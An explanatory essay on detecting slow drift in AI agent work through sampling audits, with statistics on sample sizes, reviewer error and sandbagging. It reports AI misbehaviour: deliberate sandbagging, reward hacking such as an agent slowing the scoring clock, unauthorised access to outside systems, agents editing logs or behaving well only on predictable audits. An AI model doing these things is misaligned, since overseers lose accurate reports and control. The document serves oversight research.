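# Aggregate auditing: detecting slow drift across many AI actions

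## What slow drift is, and why checking one action at a time misses it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself. It reads instructions, calls tools such as a code editor or a search engine, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies run thousands of these agents on programming, data analysis and research, and people read only a small part of what the agents do. The obvious way to oversee them is to have a person or another model approve or reject each command, code change or finished task separately. Aggregate auditing supplements this by judging many actions together to find changes too small to show in any one of them.

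A *trace* is the stored record of one agent run, made up of the instructions, the tool calls and their outputs, and the model's reasoning where the developer keeps it. A *per-action check* evaluates one action or one trace on its own. An *aggregate audit* is any check that evaluates many traces or results together, such as counting faults in a random sample or reading two code changes side by side to see whether they conflict. Some faults exist only in the combination. For example, one agent writes a function assuming that another part of the program has already cleaned the user's input, while a second agent writes that other part assuming that the function does the cleaning. The program now has a security hole, although a reviewer could fairly have passed either change on its own.

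*Drift* is a gradual change in the rate or severity of faults, or in what the agent tends to do. A *defect* is a fault in one task that is small by itself and could be an honest mistake, such as a test that skips an awkward case or a wrong unit in a table. The possibility of an honest mistake causes most of the difficulty. A reviewer who finds a defect learns something about the task but very little about the agent, because good agents and good engineers make such mistakes at some steady rate. The *baseline* is that steady rate, or whatever earlier score later measurements are compared with.

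### Where drift comes from

The simplest source of slow drift is a change in the model or in its scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. If a new version causes more defects, the defect rate jumps in each workflow that adopts it, but the combined rate climbs slowly when teams switch over several weeks. A change in how the model is used can also cause drift. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses bad tendencies that testing might have missed and attributes the remaining risk to shifts in internal use, such as heavy use of a previously unused scaffold.

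Quality can also erode even when the model doesn't change, because agents build on their own earlier work. For example, if an agent copies a clumsy function, the next agent has two clumsy functions to copy from.

If the standards of the tests and reviewers slip, the defect rate a developer measures can stay flat or even fall while the true rate rises. Faults do collect in these checks. As the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia reported in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them all. These environments are automatically scored practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. More than 10% of those in use had broken tasks, wrong settings or openings for reward hacking, meaning ways to score well without doing the task. Anthropic already checked environments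 before training, and says this check caught many faults but missed others. The 10% is a single measurement, so it doesn't show whether standards had slipped or had always been that loose.

The last source of drift is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately and often does slightly worse than it could on some kinds of work. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to do this, but the possibility still matters for audit design because a model trying to underperform unnoticed would make errors that look like honest mistakes. Individual traces would therefore offer little evidence of intent. Auditors can instead count defects across many traces and consider intent only after they find a change that needs explaining.

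### One defect and ten thousand tasks

In this example, an invented company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a week, and each task leaves one trace. For a long time 2% of the tasks contain a defect, and then the rate rises to 3%. All the figures, including the prices below, are made up to compare different methods on one scale.

| Kind of check | Price per task | Price for a whole week |
|---|---|---|
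| A model reads the trace | $1 | $10,000 |
| An expert reads the trace | $50 | $500,000 |
| An agent runs the task again | $10 | $100,000 |

Suppose a reviewer finds a defect in one trace. A defect is 1.5 times as likely if the defect rate is 3% as if it is 2%, so the finding favours 3% over 2% by 1.5 to 1. A manager who had put the chance of drift at 1 in 100 should raise it to about 1.5 in 100, which is still too low to justify a meeting. A trace with no defect is even weaker evidence, favouring 2% over 3% by about 1.01 to 1.

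Evidence from independent tasks multiplies, however. With *k* defects among *n* tasks, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the whole record is at 3% than at 2%) is

(0.03 / 0.02)^*k* × (0.97 / 0.98)^(*n* − *k*)

and its natural logarithm is *k* ln 1.5 + (*n* − *k*) ln(0.97/0.98). A full week at the new rate brings about 300 defects and 9,700 sound tasks. The defects contribute 300 × 0.4055, or about 121.6. The sound tasks take away 9,700 × 0.01026, or about 99.5. That leaves about 22, and e raised to that power is roughly 4 billion. The same manager, with the same starting doubts, should now be all but certain that the rate is nearer 3% than 2%.

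A week at the old rate, with 200 defects, gives a logarithm of about −19.4, or about 270 million to 1 in favour of "2%". The evidence stops favouring "2%" at around 247 defects.

The calculation optimistically assumes that someone reads every trace and never misjudges one, that only two rates are possible, and that the tasks are independent. If one faulty software library causes defects in forty tasks, those defects are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty. But odds of billions to one are far higher than any decision requires, so a company can read a sample of the week's traces and still learn enough. The right sample size depends on how small a change the company wants to catch.

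Even a perfect per-action check, one that flags every defect, would not have revealed the drift on its own. Suppose it raises 200 flags in an ordinary week and 300 a week after the change. Staff fix each fault, write "honest mistake" on the ticket and close it. They are right to do so, because ticket 250 looks exactly like ticket 50. To find the increase, somebody has to count the tickets and compare the total with last month's. This takes very little effort and turns the output of a per-action check into an aggregate audit.

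With a perfect check and diligent staff, the drift would do the company little harm beyond the added repair time, but real checks miss some defects. If the check catches 60% of them, 80 a week get through at the old defect rate and 120 at the new one. The 40 extra defects end up in code and results that later agents will use.

### Diffuse and concentrated failures

How well counting faults protects against harm depends on how many faults it takes to cause that harm. In a *diffuse failure*, the harm takes many small faults, each only weak evidence of a problem. A *concentrated failure* is harm caused by one or a few actions, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a database or breaking into a system outside its assigned work.

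The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a closely related distinction. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so its overseers care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Slow oversight is acceptable there because the system can be corrected before much harm builds up. In the invented company, the drift adds 100 defects a week, so an audit that takes four weeks to detect it lets through 400 extra defects, each one small. Four weeks is soon enough if the company can then find the cause and repair most of the damage, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the deleted database.

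Random audits work well in the low-stakes case. The overseer picks, say, 2% of real actions at random, has experts review them carefully, and checks that bad ones are no more common than expected. Because the sample comes from real work, a model gains nothing by behaving well only when it recognises a test. To pass the audit, it would have to behave well nearly all the time or get its bad actions past the experts. The second possibility is an *auditing failure*, in which a reviewer examines the trace of a bad action and sees nothing wrong with it. Sampling more actions does little to fix this if the reviewer can't recognise the fault.

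One weakness of random audits is that they can easily miss concentrated failures when bad actions are rare. If an auditor samples a fraction *f* of actions and *b* actions are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*b*. If only one action is bad, an auditor who samples 2% of actions has a 98% chance of missing it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude, the company's model, might have had internet access by mistake. The scan found three incidents in which Claude had got into real outside systems without authorisation. If each incident left one transcript, a random 2% audit would have covered about 2,800 transcripts and had a 6% chance of including any of the three. The targeted scan missed a fourth incident because it left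 out a group of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a crude filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is too few to shift any average that a random sample could measure.

The second weakness is delay. If hundreds of copies of an agent misbehave in the same hour, a 2% sample will almost certainly include some of their actions, but the damage may be done before a reviewer reads any of them. Against rare or sudden harm, overseers do better with an inexpensive monitor that checks every action and sends the most suspicious ones to experts, tight limits on what each agent can access or change, and the power to stop the agents when the number of flags suddenly rises.

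Those safeguards do little against a diffuse failure. A monitor that ranks actions by suspicion is unlikely to put an ordinary bug near the top, and permission limits do not stop an agent from doing mediocre work within its permissions.

### How Anthropic argues about diffuse sandbagging

Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview contains the clearest published attempt by a developer to reason about a diffuse failure. It lists six pathways by which a model could raise the risk of later catastrophe. The first is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety-relevant research that Anthropic's own models do. The model would write buggy or slow code, report fake data, pursue unpromising ideas or offer false conclusions more often than its general ability would predict. Each act could be as simple as doing poor work when an easy chance arises.

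Anthropic argues that this sandbagging was unlikely to do great harm. To matter, the model would have to underperform very often while keeping the number and severity of its faults close enough to its record in other domains that nobody would investigate. Anthropic concedes that rare, mild sandbagging could plausibly get past its tests, but argues that it would do little damage. It says researchers would informally notice sandbagging that was frequent and severe enough to do damage, because they pay close attention to the quality of what Claude produces.

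The argument doesn't rule out sandbagging that is frequent enough to do harm but too rare for researchers to notice. It assumes that the harmful rate is higher than the noticeable rate, and Anthropic gives a number for neither. People are bad at noticing small changes in a rate. In the invented company, an engineer who reads 50 traces a week sees an average of one defect a week before the drift and one and a half after it, a difference no one would notice. Anthropic may well be right that a rise from 2% to 3% would not ruin a research programme, but people would also miss somewhat larger changes, especially when the work is new and nobody knows what a normal error rate would be.

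The comparison with other domains is sounder in principle. It is an aggregate audit that tests whether the model does worse on safety work than its results elsewhere would predict. Anthropic reports that, from model to model, scores on its safety-relevant test tasks have improved in a pattern similar to scores on its capability tests, which is evidence against a large gap on test tasks. It is less direct evidence about daily research, where tasks are untidy and often have no score. A comparison between domains would also miss a model that did slightly worse at everything.

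Anthropic grades each of its reasons for confidence by how much assurance it adds, and it graded monitoring "weak" for diffuse sandbagging. It thought a model that sandbagged regularly was fairly likely to reveal this in its written reasoning often enough to be caught. But a model might not put that reasoning in writing, which would leave monitors with nothing to detect. Anthropic graded monitoring "moderate" for the second pathway, in which a model undermines safety research through a few well-chosen acts. Those acts would look clearly wrong to anyone who saw them, and catching even a small share would prompt a search for the rest. Someone who caught a single instance of diffuse sandbagging would treat it as a bug and just fix it.

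Anthropic's general habit of not trusting the model's work got the opposite grades, "moderate" against diffuse sandbagging and "weak" against targeted undermining. Staff already review the model's output and validate important results for ordinary reasons, and these checks catch poor work whether it is deliberate or accidental. Sandbagging could still cause large delays, though. For projects that are some staff member's main priority, Anthropic judged selective sandbagging unlikely to lead it to fundamentally wrong conclusions, or to *more than quadruple* the time needed to get a given experiment or safeguard right. It also expected this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

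By August, Anthropic had changed the structure of its argument to address diffuse sandbagging in a separate claim. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, Claim 5.1 holds that catastrophic harm from reversible threats "other than diffuse sandbagging" is likely to be mitigated, and Claim 5.2 holds the same of diffuse sandbagging. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the core of Claim 5.1 as the argument that a model could hardly succeed even once without being caught at least once. Being caught once does not end a diffuse failure, so a separate claim makes sense. Claim 5.1 runs to about six pages, while Claim 5.2 takes up less than one. Over the same months, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to increased uncertainty.

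thezvi accepts that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time, but doubts that this holds for underperformance that comes from something like a lack of motivation, which he thinks already exists to some degree. He agrees that the effect is probably too small to be a serious problem at present and finds the argument overconfident even so. He also objects that the threat model leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. The April report had the same exclusion. For a risk assessment about misaligned models that is a defensible boundary, but it puts most drift outside the assessment, since changed scaffolds, eroding code and slack tests need no bad intent from anyone.

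On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the fuller access the company has since announced for independent evaluators, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They could test whether the report's reasoning is coherent, but they would have needed the traces to find out whether the model's defect rate on safety research differs from its rate elsewhere.

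## Random samples: estimating how often something goes wrong

Experts can read 200 of the invented company's 10,000 weekly traces for $10,000, a fiftieth of the cost of reading them all. A sampling audit uses those 200 to estimate the week's defect rate and how far off that estimate could be. The calculations below assume a perfect reviewer, who flags every defect and nothing else. Real reviewers miss some defects and flag some traces that have none, which changes the estimate, but sampling has limits even when reviewers make no mistakes.

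### Drawing the sample

The audit begins with a written definition of a defect, which is harder to write for agents than for invoices. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the same request can produce different acceptable answers, so the definition has to allow for variation and still catch real faults. It should also specify what to count. If the company counts defective tasks, a trace with three faults counts once. If someone rewrites the definition in June, the May and June rates are no longer comparable, and an apparent drift may come from the new wording.

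Next the auditor lists every trace that could be drawn, including those from abandoned tasks and from teams that keep their logs elsewhere. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of public company audits, requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected. A larger sample doesn't make up for traces missing from the list, because they can't be selected.

The auditor then draws from the list at random after the work is done. If the agent or the staff supervising it knew beforehand which tasks an expert would read, they could take more care over those. The auditor has to read everything in the sample, including the long records. Huo and colleagues mention that the record of a single long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Reviewers who swap long records for shorter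 ones remove some of the hardest tasks from the sample.

Reading ten traces from each of 20 projects saves time, because reviewers spend much of their time learning what a project is about, but it makes the estimate less precise, because tasks in one project tend to share their faults. If *m* is the number of traces read per project and *r* the correlation between defects in the same project, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten traces per project and a modest correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, so the 200 reads give about as precise an estimate as 105 independent ones.

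Agent developers have no common standard for drawing traces to read (trajectory sampling) or for setting acceptable failure thresholds. Huo and colleagues describe both as judgments that each project makes for itself. Most of the methods below come from financial auditors and factory inspectors, who have been sampling for much longer.

### From a count to a range

Suppose the expert finds defects in 4 of the 200 traces. The best single estimate of the defect rate is 4/200, or 2%. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding exactly *k* defective traces among *n* follows the binomial distribution:

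P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

An exact 95% interval contains the values of *p* that fit the count reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate at which 4 or more defects would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 4 in 200, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 55 to 504 defective tasks in the week. The company can't tell from this sample whether its usual 2% has halved or doubled.

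Many people learn a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the estimated rate. It works badly when defects are few. For 4 in 200 it gives 0.1% to 3.9%, and the upper limit is too low. For 1 in 200 its lower limit is below zero. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends the Wilson interval instead, which can't go negative and gives 0.8% to 5.0% for 4 in 200. The page also describes the exact method, for very small samples or counts. In its example, with 4 defective items among 20, even a 90% interval runs from about 7% to 40%.

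The true defect rate may be above zero even when a sample contains no defects. The 95% upper bound is the defect rate *p* at which a sample of *n* tasks would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. For the company, 200 clean reads would give an upper bound of 1.5%, or 150 defective tasks a week. To support a claim that a fault occurs in fewer than one task in a thousand, the company would need 3,000 clean reads, which would cost $150,000.

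In a PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate in some control, such as a required signature. If the auditor finds no failures in 60 items, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. This matches the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%. With two failures, the upper bound rises to about 10%, so the auditor may no longer draw that conclusion.

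Population size barely affects any of these calculations. *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a case where the basic formula gives a sample size of 100. After correction for population size, the auditor needs 91 items from a population of 1,000, 99 from 10,000 and 100 from 20,000 or more. So a rule such as "read 2% of everything" is a poor way to choose a sample size. A small team with 1,000 tasks a week would read only 20 of them, and a company with a million would read 20,000.

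### How many reads it takes to see a change

To detect drift, the company has to distinguish a new rate from the old one. It must choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real change. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when the rate is still 2%, looks only for increases, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate is 3%. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula, in which *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one:

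*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 2% and 3%, the bracket equals 37.4. Squaring it gives about 1,400 reads, which would cost $70,000 in expert time. The company would expect 28 defects among 1,400 traces at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 37 defects. NIST also gives a correction for the fact that defects come in whole numbers, which adds 100 reads.

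The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so detecting a small change takes a very large sample. The last column of the table is based on 200 reads a week, all after the change.

| Rise from a known 2% | Reads needed | Expert cost | Time at 200 reads a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 2.5% | 5,200 | $260,000 | 26 weeks |
| to 3% | 1,400 | $70,000 | 7 weeks |
| to 4% | 390 | $19,500 | 2 weeks |

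These times assume a single test at the end. A company that tests again every week and stops at the first bad result will have a false alarm rate above 5%, unless it uses a method built for repeated testing.

The table's figures also hold only if the company knows the old rate exactly. Estimating a 2% rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 19,000 reads, nearly two years at 200 a week, and few companies will keep the same model and tools that long. Without a trusted baseline, the company has to compare two fresh samples, one from before the suspected change and one from after it. Because chance now affects both estimates, achieving the same statistical power takes about 3,000 reads in each sample, for a total of $300,000.

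The company should keep the full sample of 1,400 traces even if they all come from a single week. The sample would then cover 14% of that week's work, and GAO recommends a correction when a sample exceeds 5% of the population. The correction would cut the 1,400 to about 1,230, which is valid for estimating how many defects that week's tasks contain. But drift is a change in the process that will also produce next week's tasks, and even reading every trace from one week would leave some doubt about that process.

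### Passing or failing a week's work

Manufacturers have long used small samples to decide whether to accept a delivery, a practice called acceptance sampling. US military agencies and researchers at Columbia University developed tables for it during the Second World War. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes how these tables became a single military standard in 1950, then American and international standards in the 1970s. The buyer and producer agree on an acceptable quality level, the defect rate that the buyer will normally accept. The buyer also sets the lot tolerance percent defective, a much higher defect rate that the inspection should almost never let through. A sampling plan specifies how many items to inspect and the most defects to allow.

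The company might read 200 traces and pass the week if 7 or fewer contain defects. The chance of passing depends on the true defect rate.

| True defect rate | Chance that the week passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 3% | 75% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 6% | 8% |

A plan of this size would very probably catch a botched update that tripled the defect rate, but it is nearly useless against the drift in the example because it would pass three out of four weeks at a 3% defect rate. A company that sees only a column of weekly passes could easily overlook this weakness.

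Factories inspect more efficiently in two ways. One is double sampling, described in an ASTM industry standard. The inspector takes a second sample only when the first is inconclusive, so clearly good and clearly bad lots take less work to judge. The other is to vary how closely they inspect. The military standard has rules for switching between normal, reduced and tightened inspection, so evidence that a producer is missing the agreed level leads to closer inspection of later lots.

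A factory can hold a delivery until the inspector has finished, but the company's agents merge code and hand over results all week, and other agents build on that work before anyone has drawn a sample. The company can delay using the work, which gives up much of the speed it uses the agents for, or it can treat a week whose sample fails inspection as a signal to investigate and repair.

### Rare faults

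Some faults should never happen, such as an agent switching off a security check to make its code run. Here the company wants to know whether there are any at all. If *b* of *N* traces are bad and the auditor reads *n*, the chance of seeing none of the bad ones is

[(*N* − *b*)! (*N* − *n*)!] / [*N*! (*N* − *b* − *n*)!]

This is the hypergeometric formula, which accounts for the auditor never drawing the same trace twice. For 200 reads from 10,000, it agrees closely with the simpler formula given earlier for a 2% audit. Under both, the auditor will almost certainly miss a single bad task and has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of ten. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 2,600 reads, which cost $130,000. If there is only one bad task, a 95% chance of finding it requires 9,500 reads.

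Financial auditors call this kind of check discovery sampling. They expect the whole inventory to comply, and a single defective item in the sample often triggers some action, according to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance on searching for contamination from PNNL, a US national laboratory, uses the same hypergeometric model. It notes that factories also use this model in plans that accept a lot only if the sample has no defective items.

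The method only suits faults whose normal rate is close to zero. If the company applied it to ordinary defects, which occur at a healthy rate of 2%, a sample of 200 would contain at least one defect 98% of the time, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. The expert can still use the same reads for both purposes, counting ordinary defects to estimate their rate and escalating any forbidden act immediately. By the rule of three, finding no forbidden acts in 200 reads can't rule out a rate of up to about 1.5% of tasks.

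### Reading more where the risk is greater

A simple random sample spends most of its reads on routine work. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 weekly tasks change login or payment code and the other 9,000 are routine. A sample of 200 would include about 20 of the risky tasks, too few to learn much about them. In *stratified sampling* the auditor divides the traces into groups and draws separately from each. To get an overall rate, the auditor weights each group's rate by the group's share of all tasks:

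overall rate = Σ (*N*_*h* / *N*) × (*k*_*h* / *n*_*h*)

Here *N*_*h* is the number of tasks in group *h*, *n*_*h* the number read and *k*_*h* the number found defective. Suppose the expert reads 100 traces from each group and finds 11 defects among the risky tasks and 1 among the routine ones. Weighting each group by its share of all tasks gives an overall rate of 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2%. Without the weights, the expert would have divided 12 defects by 200 reads and reported 6%, three times too high, because the company drew half its sample from the risky tasks, which make up only 10% of the total.

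This split makes the estimate of the overall rate only slightly more precise. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 0.95 percentage points, compared with 0.99 for a simple random sample of the same size. The best split here, about 50 risky and 150 routine traces, would lower it to 0.85, which would take about 270 traces with a simple random sample. An even split is less precise because the routine group has nine tenths of the tasks, so each defect found there stands for 90 tasks. One more defect among the 100 routine traces would have moved the estimate from 2% to 2.9%.

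Separate rates are more useful for explaining a change. If the risky tasks grow from 1,000 to 2,000 a week while the total stays the same, the overall defect rate rises from 2% to 3% even though the agents do each kind of work as well as before. A single overall rate would make this look like a decline in quality. The two group rates would show that only the mix of tasks had changed. The company might then need more reviewers for payment code, but it would have no reason to replace the model.

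Stratifying also reduces the number of reads needed to find rare faults if the auditor knows roughly where they are. If all ten bad tasks are among the 1,000 risky ones, reading about 260 tasks from that group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 2,600 from the whole week. If the bad tasks are somewhere else, those 260 reads will find nothing.

*Risk-weighted sampling* takes the same idea further by giving each trace its own probability of selection, for example one based on a monitor's suspicion score. The auditor then counts each defect found as 1/*π* tasks, where *π* is the probability with which the auditor drew that trace:

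overall rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (1/*π*_*i*), summed over the defective traces in the sample

A defect counts as two tasks if its trace had a 50% chance of selection, and as 200 if the chance was 0.5%. A single defect of the second kind adds two percentage points to the company's rate. The method therefore works well when the suspicion scores are good, but gives erratic estimates when defects appear in traces that the monitor rated harmless. No trace should have a selection probability of zero, because the audit could not account for defects in it.

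Financial auditors have long used a version of this called monetary unit sampling. They sample individual dollars instead of invoices, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) still includes the method and states that auditors using complex statistical methods should generally consult a sampling specialist. The company has no equally obvious measure of size, but it could use the number of other programs that depend on a piece of code, or the permissions the agent held.

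Auditors check all of the largest items instead of sampling them. The PCAOB tells them to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of missing an error, such as one where a single misstatement could exceed the total they can tolerate. They sample the rest, use the errors in the sample to estimate the total for that group, and add the errors from the items they examined in full. The company could likewise have an expert read every trace in which an agent deleted production data, and keep random sampling for work where one fault does little harm.

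### When the records are wrong

These calculations measure the uncertainty that comes from reading some traces instead of all of them. GAO calls this precision and distinguishes it from accuracy. It gives the example of estimating the average weight of its male employees from a year-old list. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still describes last year's employees. The company has the same problem if its list of traces differs from the work its agents did.

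A sample of logged tasks can miss drift when some tasks aren't logged. Suppose 5% of tasks leave no trace because the logging program crashes on very long runs, and 22% of those runs contain a defect. The sample still shows a 2% defect rate, while the true rate is 3%, so the missing logs hide all of the example's drift. Reading more of the recorded traces won't reveal it. PCAOB makes the same point about accounts, where an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor starts from the shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears in the books. Similarly, the company can start from its code repository or its bills for model use, draw 300 entries and look for the matching traces. If it finds all 300, the rule of three puts the missing share at no more than about 1%.

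Sometimes the auditor can't open a trace drawn from the list. In tests of controls, the PCAOB has auditors ordinarily count such an item as a failure and consider why it is missing. If the auditor draws 200 traces, can't open 6 and finds 4 defects in the others, this rule gives a defect rate of 10 in 200, or 5%. Leaving out the missing traces would give 4 in 194, or 2.1%. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, but it stops anyone from lowering the measured defect rate by losing records.

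A trace can also be incomplete. Huo and colleagues describe business agents that may make hundreds of calls to other software through several sub-agents, and they note that raw agent logs follow no common standard. If the main trace stores only what each sub-agent reported back, an expert reading it may miss problems that the reports left out. Agents may also act through channels that nobody logs, such as a script they schedule to run after the task ends.

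Altered records are worse than missing ones because they look complete. An agent with permission to edit its own log could delete a failed test, and ordinary software can do similar damage by cutting off long outputs. Outside investigators may also have to work from incomplete or altered transcripts, as they did after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The company can reduce this risk by sending each entry, as it is written, to storage that the agents can't change. It can then compare a random sample of traces with a second record, such as the model provider's log of the same calls.

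Even when the records are perfect, a sample can mislead if agents can predict which tasks will be audited. If the auditor always reads Tuesday's tasks, or only those from two well-documented projects, an agent could learn to be careful only on those tasks. The sample's defect rate would then be correct for the audited tasks but too low for the rest. Drawing from the whole period with fresh random numbers removes the pattern, provided agents can't read the audit schedule or the reviewers' notes.

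Some defects leave no sign in the trace, so even a perfect reviewer would miss them. An agent may take a figure from an out-of-date table and then use it correctly, or write code that fails only under real traffic. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. The same question applies to an estimated defect rate of 2%, because that estimate covers only the defects that a trace can show.

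If that visible share stays constant, the audit can still detect drift, although it needs more reads. Suppose traces show 60% of all defects. A rise in the true rate from 2% to 3% then appears as a rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. But if the developer stops storing the model's reasoning in the same month and the visible share falls to 40%, the measured rate stays at 1.2% and the audit doesn't detect the drift. The company should record every change to its logging alongside the defect rate, and read some traces in both the old and the new format before comparing the months before and after the change.

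## How errors by the reviewer change the estimate

The invented company wants to replace its 200 weekly expert reads with thousands of model reads at $1 each. But a larger sample doesn't correct the reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer's *sensitivity* is the share of real defects it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound traces it flags. Suppose the company's model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

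In an ordinary week, 200 of the 10,000 tasks contain a defect. The model flags 160 of those and 490 of the 9,800 sound traces, for a total of 650, or 6.5% of all tasks. This is more than three times the true rate of 2%. After the drift to 3%, it flags 240 defective traces and 485 sound ones, or 7.25% of all tasks. The flagged rate has therefore risen by only about 12%, although the true rate has risen by 50%.

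### Correcting the flagged rate

If the company knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the flags. *Specificity* is 1 minus the false-positive rate, here 95%, and the correction is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the ordinary week, the formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. For 7.25%, it gives 3%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

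The correction removes the bias, but the false flags still add noise. Putting 6.5% and 7.25% into the earlier sample-size formula gives about 6,900 reads, five times as many as a perfect reviewer would need. Using the model would still cost much less, at $6,900 compared with $70,000 for 1,400 expert reads.

Changes in the error rates are a harder problem. If the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 5.8% while the defect rate stays at 2%, the flagged rate also reaches 7.25%, and the formula wrongly gives a defect rate of 3%. A new reviewer prompt or a switch to longer traces could easily cause such a rise. The company can't distinguish this from a real change using the flags alone, so it needs separate checks on whether its reviewer has changed.

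The company also has to measure the false-positive rate very accurately to begin with, because each percentage point of error in it moves the corrected rate by about 1.3 points. If the 5% comes from 1,000 sound traces, its margin of error is about 1.35 points, which makes the corrected rate uncertain by almost ±1.8 points. To reduce that uncertainty to ±0.5 points, experts would have to confirm about 12,500 traces as sound, at a cost of roughly $620,000. Comparing one week with another is easier, since a constant error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts both weeks' corrected rates by the same amount.

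The formula breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because it then divides by almost zero. Such a reviewer flags sound and defective traces about equally often. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found one while testing ways to detect agents that quietly fail to finish a task. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and the final state of a database determined whether each run had succeeded. Mistral-24B, a mid-sized language model, judged 99% of the runs to be failures. Most of its verdicts were correct because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, but they gave almost no information about which ones.

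Naagarajan and Streif then evaluated the probability the model gave for each verdict, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5. The model's probabilities scored 0.433, while counting the steps in each run scored 0.716. A successful run and an abandoned one could end in the same polite hand-off to a human, which gave the model little evidence to tell them apart. This test used one model as judge with one prompt, but they also cite a parallel study of five judges and five prompting strategies in which no combination exceeded 0.65.

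### Published tests of model reviewers

Models have done much better at spotting misbehaviour that leaves clearer signs. METR (2025) released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, to test model reviewers against human labels. Staff and contractors read 2,690 of them, confirmed 1,014 as benign and labelled 1,676 with some behaviour of concern. METR then had various models score the reviewed transcripts from 0 to 10 for reward hacking or sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, the best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

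These percentages depend heavily on where the examples came from. METR found 103 cases of reward hacking in ordinary runs, but it searched for deliberate sandbagging and found none. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without getting caught, and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the recorded reasoning. Many of these examples are obvious, and METR warns that reviewers may do worse on real cases. Subtle sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. METR suggests that detecting it might require comparing performance across tasks and looking at trends.

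The reviewers also missed some blatant cases. In one, an agent asked to speed up a program instead slowed the clock used to score it, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

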